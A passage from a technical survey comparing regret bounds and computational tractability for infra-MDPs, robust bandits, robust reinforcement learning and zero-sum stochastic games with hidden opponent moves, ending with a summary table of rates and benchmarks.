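The lower bound still shows that no algorithm can keep regret below a power of $T$ smaller than 1 if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and a good enough estimator exists, the algorithm above keeps regret below such a power of $T$.

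Running the algorithm is a bigger problem, because in every episode it has to solve a minimax problem over all policies and all remaining models, and the fixed-point theorem does not provide a fast way to find the policy. With ten states and values rounded to the nearest hundredth, the market also has more than $10^{22}$ possible half-spaces for each step, state and action. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with a polynomial dependence on $H$, $S$ and $A$.

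The theorem also covers only episodic problems with a finite set of states that the learner can observe. Requiring few states is less restrictive here than for ordinary MDPs, since merging the states of a large MDP into groups yields a small infra-MDP that still describes the environment correctly. The regret bound then depends on the number of groups, though the benchmark may be lower.

### Robust linear bandits

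The same method improves a regret bound from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), which studied bandits in which every arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, and already used maximin regret. In the linear case, each hypothesis is a point in a $Z$-dimensional space, and that point determines the coefficients of the linear equations that define the credal sets. For example, a shop might assume that average sales fall linearly with the price, at an unknown rate, and assume nothing else about its customers. Kosoy's bound grows as $Z^2\sqrt{T}$, and Appel and Kosoy reduce the $Z^2$ to $Z$, as in ordinary linear bandits. Neither bound depends on the number of arms or outcomes. Both get worse if the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of distributions at a small angle, because a small error in the hypothesis can then change the credal set a lot.

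An efficient algorithm exists for one version of this problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, assume that the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and that the reward is linear. Their learner repeats one arm for a block of rounds and keeps a record of the average outcomes of earlier blocks. To score an arm, it adds to the reward of each possible outcome a penalty for being unlike the record, multiplied by a number $\lambda$, and takes the lowest total. It plays the arm with the highest score, and ends the block once the observed average has strayed far enough from the record. This can happen only about $\log T$ times. A block of $n$ rounds costs about $\lambda + n/\lambda$, so the total regret is about

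$$\lambda\log T + \frac{T}{\lambda},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithm, if $\lambda = \sqrt{T}$. An earlier version with blocks of fixed length had regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement, working from the researchers' notes.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list, or letting the arms form a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is still hard. So although planning in an infra-MDP is easy as long as the worst distribution in each credal set is easy to find, this does not guarantee an efficient learner. Whether their techniques can provide one is still an open question.

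## Do the infra-MDP regret results have counterparts in robust reinforcement learning?

They do, but the closest ones come from research on games. In most papers on robust reinforcement learning, the learner gets its data from a nominal model and never interacts with the Nature it has to guard against. An infra-MDP learner has no nominal model, and all its data come from a Nature that may change its behaviour at any time. Work on zero-sum stochastic games with a hidden opponent makes the same assumption and uses almost the same benchmark.

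### Data from a nominal model

*ORVIT* (2025) and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) set up the problem in the same way. There is a nominal kernel, which the learner does not know, and an uncertainty set around it. In episode $k$ the learner picks a policy $\pi_k$, runs it in the nominal environment and updates. Write $W(\pi)$ for the worst-case value of a policy over the uncertainty set. The robust regret after $T$ episodes is

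$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big[\max_\pi W(\pi) - W(\pi_k)\Big].$$

This sum does not include the rewards the learner collects. Both papers also measure sample complexity, which is the number of steps the learner needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

The main difficulty is that states which matter in the worst case may be rare in the data. A bound in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) shows what this costs. In this version of the problem, Nature may depart from the nominal model as far as it likes but pays a penalty, whose size depends on a parameter $\beta$. With $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret is of order

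$$\big(1+\beta e^{H/\beta}\sqrt{S}\big)\, H\sqrt{C\,SA\,T},$$

leaving out logarithms and a term that hardly grows with $T$. The factor $C$ compares how often the worst-case kernel and the nominal one lead to the same state. Suppose a machine breaks down in one episode in 1,000 under the nominal kernel and in one in 10 under the worst-case kernel. To see 50 breakdowns, the learner needs about 50,000 nominal episodes, while 500 would do under the worst-case kernel. Here $C$ is at least 100, which makes the regret bound at least 10 times as large as it would be with $C=1$. If the machine never breaks in the nominal environment, the learner cannot find out what to do with a broken one, and there is no finite $C$. The first factor matters too. With $H=S=10$, it is about 87 for $\beta=10$ and about 70,000 for $\beta=1$.

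Robust regret bounds of this kind limit the maximin shortfall in the nominal environment, but they do not limit maximin regret in general. The nominal kernel belongs to the uncertainty set, so each $\pi_k$ earns at least $W(\pi_k)$ in the nominal environment, and the shortfall there is at most the robust regret. Maximin regret takes the worst case over all environments consistent with the model, including those where Nature behaves differently from episode to episode. In those environments, the learner would see different data and choose different policies, which the theorem does not cover.

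Low maximin regret does not imply low robust regret either. Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky arm has an average reward of 0.6 in the nominal environment but as little as 0.3 elsewhere in the uncertainty set. A learner that always pulls the risky arm in the nominal environment beats the maximin benchmark by 0.1 per round, yet its robust regret grows by 0.2 per round. Robust regret suits training a policy in one environment for use in another, while maximin regret is the better measure when rewards count during learning.

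### Known sets and an unknown adversary

In *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013), the learner interacts with the adversarial process itself. It knows a set $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ for every state-action pair. At some pairs, Nature may pick any member of the set on each visit, possibly in response to the past. Every other pair has a fixed distribution. The learner sees states and rewards but not Nature's choices. It also doesn't know which pairs are adversarial or what the fixed distributions are. The benchmark is the maximin value for a planner who knows both.

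Appel and Kosoy describe this earlier work as a very narrow special case of their own, in which the kernel's value is "always either a singleton or equal to a known set". The description is accurate, since a fixed pair has a credal set with a single unknown member and an adversarial pair has the known set. The learner never has to find the shape of a credal set. If the known set for the tigers is the interval from 0.08 to 0.2, the benchmark is the guarantee for that whole interval, even if the risk only moves between 0.08 and 0.1. An infra-Bayesian learner could also have the narrower interval as a hypothesis.

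Lim and colleagues show why the learner cannot simply treat every pair as fixed. Take this version of their example, with three options:

- Option 1 earns 0.5 per period.
- Option 2 leads to a junction, where Nature chooses between a region that earns 0.6 and a second junction.
- Option 3 leads directly to the second junction, where Nature chooses between a region that earns 0.6 and one that earns 0.25.

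The learner tries options 2 and 3 for 1,000 periods each, and Nature always picks a region that earns 0.6. It then uses option 2 for another 1,000 periods, and this time Nature sends the learner through both junctions to the bad region.

A learner that counts transitions now estimates the second junction at $(0.6+0.25)/2 = 0.425$, because it turned out well half the time. It estimates the first junction at $(0.6+0.425)/2 = 0.5125$, so it still prefers option 2 to option 1. But option 2 has earned only 0.425 per period on average. The estimate is too high because all the good results at the second junction came when the learner arrived by option 3. Over the 3,000 periods the learner earns 1,450, while option 1 would have earned 1,500. The loss grows in proportion to the length of the phases.

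Their algorithm, OLRM, adds a check to a standard method for ordinary MDPs:

1. It keeps a list of adversarial pairs, which is empty at first.
2. It computes a policy by backward recursion. For pairs on the list it uses the worst distribution in the known set. For all others it uses the observed frequencies plus a bonus, which is larger for pairs with few visits.
3. It follows this policy until the number of visits to some pair has doubled or a pair fails the check. Then it computes a new policy.
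4. For the check, it adds up the predicted value of the next state minus the value of the state that actually followed, over all visits to the pair. After $n$ visits, the pair fails if this sum exceeds a limit of order $H\sqrt{nS}$. It then goes on the list permanently.

Only disappointing results can make a state-action pair fail. If Nature could do harm at a pair but does not, the algorithm keeps treating the pair as fixed and collects the extra reward. Similarly, maximin regret doesn't require the learner to find out what Nature could have done.

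The regret is of order $SH^{3/2}\sqrt{AT}$ when each step pays at most 1. Lim and colleagues point out that this matches the bound for their starting method when no pair is adversarial. The algorithm is fast if the worst distribution in each known set is easy to find. In the journal version, Lim, Xu and Mannor (2016) conclude that a learner can adapt to the true uncertainty at "virtually no extra cost", though this assumes the learner starts with the right sets.

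### Opponents whose moves stay hidden

Tian and colleagues do not assume that the sets are known. In each step, the learner and an opponent move at the same time, and their moves determine the reward and the distribution of the next state. The learner knows neither the kernel nor the opponent's moves, and it cannot estimate the kernel even from unlimited data. For example, one of the opponent's moves might give the learner a 0.2 chance of success and another a 0.8 chance. If the opponent uses only the second move for 1,000 episodes, the data contain no information about the first, and the opponent can switch to it at any time. Exploring first and then settling on a policy therefore fails.

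Their algorithm, V-OL, does without a model of the game. It runs a separate bandit learner for each step and state:

1. It keeps an estimate of the value of each state at each step, starting from the highest possible value.
2. After each action, it adds the reward to the estimate for the next state. It moves the current state's estimate towards this sum plus a bonus, which shrinks with the number of visits.
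3. It charges the action with the amount by which the sum fell short of the maximum, divided by the probability of that action. The division makes up for actions that it rarely tries.
4. It lowers the probability of each action exponentially in the action's average charge.

This takes memory proportional to $HSA$, and neither the computation nor the regret depends on how many moves the opponent has. That matters a lot when there are several opponents, because the number of joint moves grows exponentially with the number of opponents.

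A parameter $G$ determines how strongly the averages favour recent episodes. For $G \ge 1$, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{G H^5 SA\,T} + \frac{HT}{G},$$

plus a term that does not grow with $T$. The first part comes from noise, which is worse if the averages rely on fewer episodes. The second comes from old data that no longer describe the opponent. An earlier version of the method, designed for training both players together, had $G=1$, which makes the second part proportional to $T$. The best choice of $G$ gives $H^2(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ once $T$ is at least $H^3SA$.

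The problem with old data is hard to avoid for an algorithm that learns separately in each state. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, explain it with a two-step game, given here in terms of rewards. Every episode passes through the same second-step state, which gives a reward of 1 in the first 990,000 episodes and 0 in the last 10,000. The average past reward is still 0.99 at the end, so over the last 10,000 episodes the first-step learner receives a total credit of about 9,950 for a state that gives no reward.

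Forgetting faster shortens the delay but leaves less data for comparing actions. If the memory covers $W$ episodes, the delay adds about $W$ to the regret and the noise adds about $T/\sqrt{W}$. The two are equal at $W=T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 for a million episodes. Liu and colleagues prove that a close relative of V-OL with a fixed rate of forgetting cannot do better than $T^{2/3}$ regret in the worst case.

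Mao and colleagues proposed that relative in 2022. In an earlier paper, from February 2026, Liu and colleagues made it adjust its rate of forgetting to the opponent. The regret is then of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{T} + (CT)^{1/3},\; \sqrt{LT}\right\}$$

in its dependence on $T$, where $C$ now measures how much the opponent's policies vary and $L$ is the number of times the opponent switches policy. With a million episodes and four switches, $\sqrt{LT}$ is 2,000, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$. If the opponent keeps varying its play, $C$ can be proportional to $T$, and the rate is $T^{2/3}$ again.

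The November 2026 algorithm reaches $\sqrt{T}$ regret against any opponent by also keeping track of the game as a whole. It keeps a long list of tables, each predicting the value of every state. For each table, it learns a policy for acting in each state if the table is right. It lowers a table's weight when the value predicted for one state exceeds the reward plus the value predicted for the next state. Before each episode, the algorithm mixes these policies in proportions that vary by state. Following the most optimistic table everywhere would keep the predictions consistent from step to step, but that table may have very little weight, which makes the estimates for it noisy. The algorithm therefore chooses the proportions that best balance consistency against noise under the worst kernel the opponent could produce.

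### When does the better rate pay off?

Appel and Kosoy scale rewards so that an episode's maximin value is at most 1, while Tian and colleagues let every step pay up to 1. Dividing the older bound by $H$ puts both on the same scale:

$$H(SA)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} \quad\text{(2020)}, \qquad H\sqrt{S^3A}\;T^{1/2} \quad\text{(2025)}.$$

The 2025 bound is smaller only if $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 40 million episodes with 10 states and 4 actions. At that point, both bounds on the average shortfall per episode equal $H/S^2$, or 0.1 for ten-step episodes. The next table gives the number of episodes after which each bound guarantees a given average shortfall when $H=S=10$ and $A=4$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

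| Bound | Shortfall 0.5 | Shortfall 0.1 | Shortfall 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 320,000 | 40 million | 40 billion |
| Appel and Kosoy | 1.6 million | 40 million | 4 billion |
| Lim and colleagues, sets known | 16,000 | 400,000 | 40 million |

So the better rate helps only a learner that needs high accuracy and has a huge number of episodes. Knowing the sets in advance makes a much bigger difference in this example, although part of the advantage in the last row comes from assuming the fixed distributions are the same at every step of an episode.

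The bound of November 2026 is $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$ on this scale. (The paper counts the states of all steps together and lets each step have a cost of up to 1, but these two differences cancel, so its formula is the same.) This bound is smaller than the 2025 bound if episodes have fewer steps than there are states. It becomes smaller than the $T^{2/3}$ bound after $H^3S^4A$ episodes, which is also 40 million for ten-step episodes but about 1.1 million for three-step ones. These figures don't predict how fast the algorithms learn in practice, because all the bounds are upper limits and may be loose.

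### What carries over between games and infra-MDPs

Appel and Kosoy call the problem of Tian and colleagues a special case of their own. Liu and colleagues object that the 2025 bound does not translate into the same bound for games with simultaneous moves. These statements are compatible. If the credal sets contain everything the opponent's moves can lead to, the opponent always behaves consistently with the resulting infra-MDP, so the regret bound applies. But the bound measures regret against a lower benchmark than the value of the simultaneous game, because Nature sees the learner's action. For example, if the learner earns 1 for matching the opponent's choice of heads or tails and 0 otherwise, flipping a fair coin guarantees an expected 1/2 in the simultaneous game. The maximin value of the infra-MDP is 0, so a learner could lose every round and still have no maximin regret.

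The learner can recover the higher benchmark by treating lotteries over actions as its actions, but this makes the rate worse. With two actions and $n$ evenly spaced lotteries, rounding to the nearest lottery adds regret of order $T/n$, and the larger set of actions raises the regret from learning to order $\sqrt{nT}$. The best choice, $n=T^{1/3}$, gives total regret of order $T^{2/3}$, the same rate as V-OL. With more than two actions, this method needs many more lotteries and does worse.

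Results about simultaneous games carry over to infra-MDPs much more easily. We can define each of the opponent's moves as a complete list of replies, one for every action of the learner. The players still move at the same time, but which reply applies depends on the learner's action, as Nature's choice does in an infra-MDP. With four actions and three corners per credal set, there are $3^4=81$ such lists per state. A regret bound that grew with the number of opponent moves would be much weaker as a result, but neither V-OL's bound nor the November 2026 bound depends on that number.

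Both therefore cover infra-MDPs whose credal sets are polytopes, but only if Nature, like the opponent in these game models, fixes a policy before each episode that depends only on the step and the state. Appel and Kosoy's theorem also lets Nature respond to earlier events in the episode. For the restricted case, the November 2026 result is a second proof that square-root regret is possible for infra-MDPs. Its benchmark, the empirical Nash value, is at least as high as the maximin value.

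### Learning without episodes

Some game results also cover a single endless run, measuring regret against the highest average reward per step that the learner can guarantee. These results require an assumption that rules out traps. In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) assume that, whatever the opponent does, the learner can reach any state within an expected $D$ steps. This assumption is close to the reversibility condition in Kosoy's learnability theorem.

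Their algorithm counts how often each pair of moves leads to each next state. From these counts it builds a set of plausible games, picks the one with the highest value and follows a maximin policy for it. With $J$ pairs of moves, the regret after $N$ steps is of order

$$\left(D S^2 J N^2\right)^{1/3}.$$

The rate improves to $DS\sqrt{JN}$ under a stronger assumption, that play reaches every state within an expected $D$ steps whatever both players do.

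Jafarnia Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2024), in *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, obtain a square-root rate under the weaker assumption. Their learner starts with a prior over kernels and updates it by Bayes' rule. From time to time it draws a kernel from its current beliefs and follows a maximin policy for that kernel. Its regret is of order $bS\sqrt{JN}$, where $b$ bounds the difference in value between any two states. If $b=D=10$, with 10 states and 16 pairs of moves, this bound becomes smaller than that of Wei and colleagues after about 16 million steps. The guarantee is an average over games drawn from the prior, whereas maximin regret covers every model in the class.

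Both algorithms estimate the kernel separately for every pair of moves, so the learner must see the opponent's moves. *Decentralized Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games with Average-Reward Objective* (Cravic, Gast and Gaujal, 2023) gives a faster method that also requires the learner to see them. This method updates estimates of long-run value without a model of the transitions, and its expected regret is of order $N^{2/3}$. An infra-MDP learner sees only the resulting state, so none of the three results applies to it.

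The algorithm of Lim and colleagues has an average-reward version in which Nature's choices stay hidden, but the sets must be known. Kosoy's theorem requires neither known sets nor visible choices, but it guarantees only that regret per step eventually becomes negligible. These results leave open how fast a learner can improve in an infra-MDP that never restarts.

### Is there a fast algorithm with square-root regret?

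Appel and Kosoy left this question open for infra-MDPs in 2025. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues still listed the corresponding question for games with hidden moves as open. Their algorithm, which they developed and analysed with help from OpenAI's GPT-6, is too slow to run except in tiny games. It can use up to $(HT+1)^{HS}$ tables over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states at each step. For 1,000 episodes of ten steps, with ten states at each step, this limit is about $10^{400}$.

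A fast algorithm for games with hidden moves would also work for infra-MDPs with the lists of replies described above, as long as its running time and regret did not depend on the number of the opponent's moves. This would answer Appel and Kosoy's question for a Nature that fixes its behaviour before each episode. A fast algorithm for infra-MDPs would not settle the question for games, because infra-MDP regret is measured against a lower benchmark.

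Fast algorithms exist if we relax one requirement. V-OL is fast, but its regret rate is $T^{2/3}$. The February 2026 algorithm comes close to $\sqrt{T}$ when the opponent rarely changes its policy. OLRM has a $\sqrt{T}$ rate if the learner knows the sets. Appel and Kosoy say that Xie and colleagues have a polynomial-time algorithm with a $\sqrt{T}$ rate for a learner that sees the opponent's moves.

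A higher benchmark would make a fast algorithm very unlikely. Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, proves that it is NP-hard to keep regret against the best policy in hindsight below a constant fraction of the number of episodes, even if episodes have only three steps. The combination lock of Tian and colleagues has only eight codes at that length, too few to be an obstacle, so the difficulty here is computational. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ plus a measure of how adversarial the transitions are. This bound is good if the kernel is nearly fixed, but if Nature changes the kernel substantially in every episode, the extra term grows as fast as $T$.

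The two algorithms with square-root regret against a hidden, unrestricted Nature track hypotheses about the whole game, and the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of states. The fast algorithms for hidden moves learn separately in each state and run into the problem of old data.

In the table below, $T$ counts episodes and $N$ counts steps. "Fast" means polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

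| Work and setting | Source of data | Benchmark | Rate | Fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*: robust MDP around a nominal model | Nominal environment | Best worst-case value of a policy | $\sqrt{T}$, if $C$ is finite | Yes |
| Lim and colleagues: known sets, unknown adversarial pairs | Adversarial process, Nature's choices hidden | Maximin value | $\sqrt{T}$ | Yes, for simple sets |
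| Tian and colleagues: unknown game | Play, opponent's moves hidden | Value of the game | $T^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026: unknown game | Play, opponent's moves hidden | Empirical Nash value | $\sqrt{T}$ to $T^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, November 2026: unknown game | Play, opponent's moves hidden | Empirical Nash value | $\sqrt{T}$ | No |
| Appel and Kosoy: unknown infra-MDP | Adversarial process, Nature's choices hidden | Maximin value, Nature sees the action | $\sqrt{T}$ | No |
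| Wei and colleagues: endless game | Play, opponent's moves visible | Guaranteed average reward | $N^{2/3}$, or $\sqrt{N}$ if play always reaches every state | Planning by value iteration |
| Jafarnia Jahromi and colleagues: endless game | Play, opponent's moves visible | Guaranteed average reward, averaged over a prior | $\sqrt{N}$ | Depends on the prior |
| Cravic and colleagues: endless game | Play, opponent's moves visible | Guaranteed average reward | $N^{2/3}$ | Yes |
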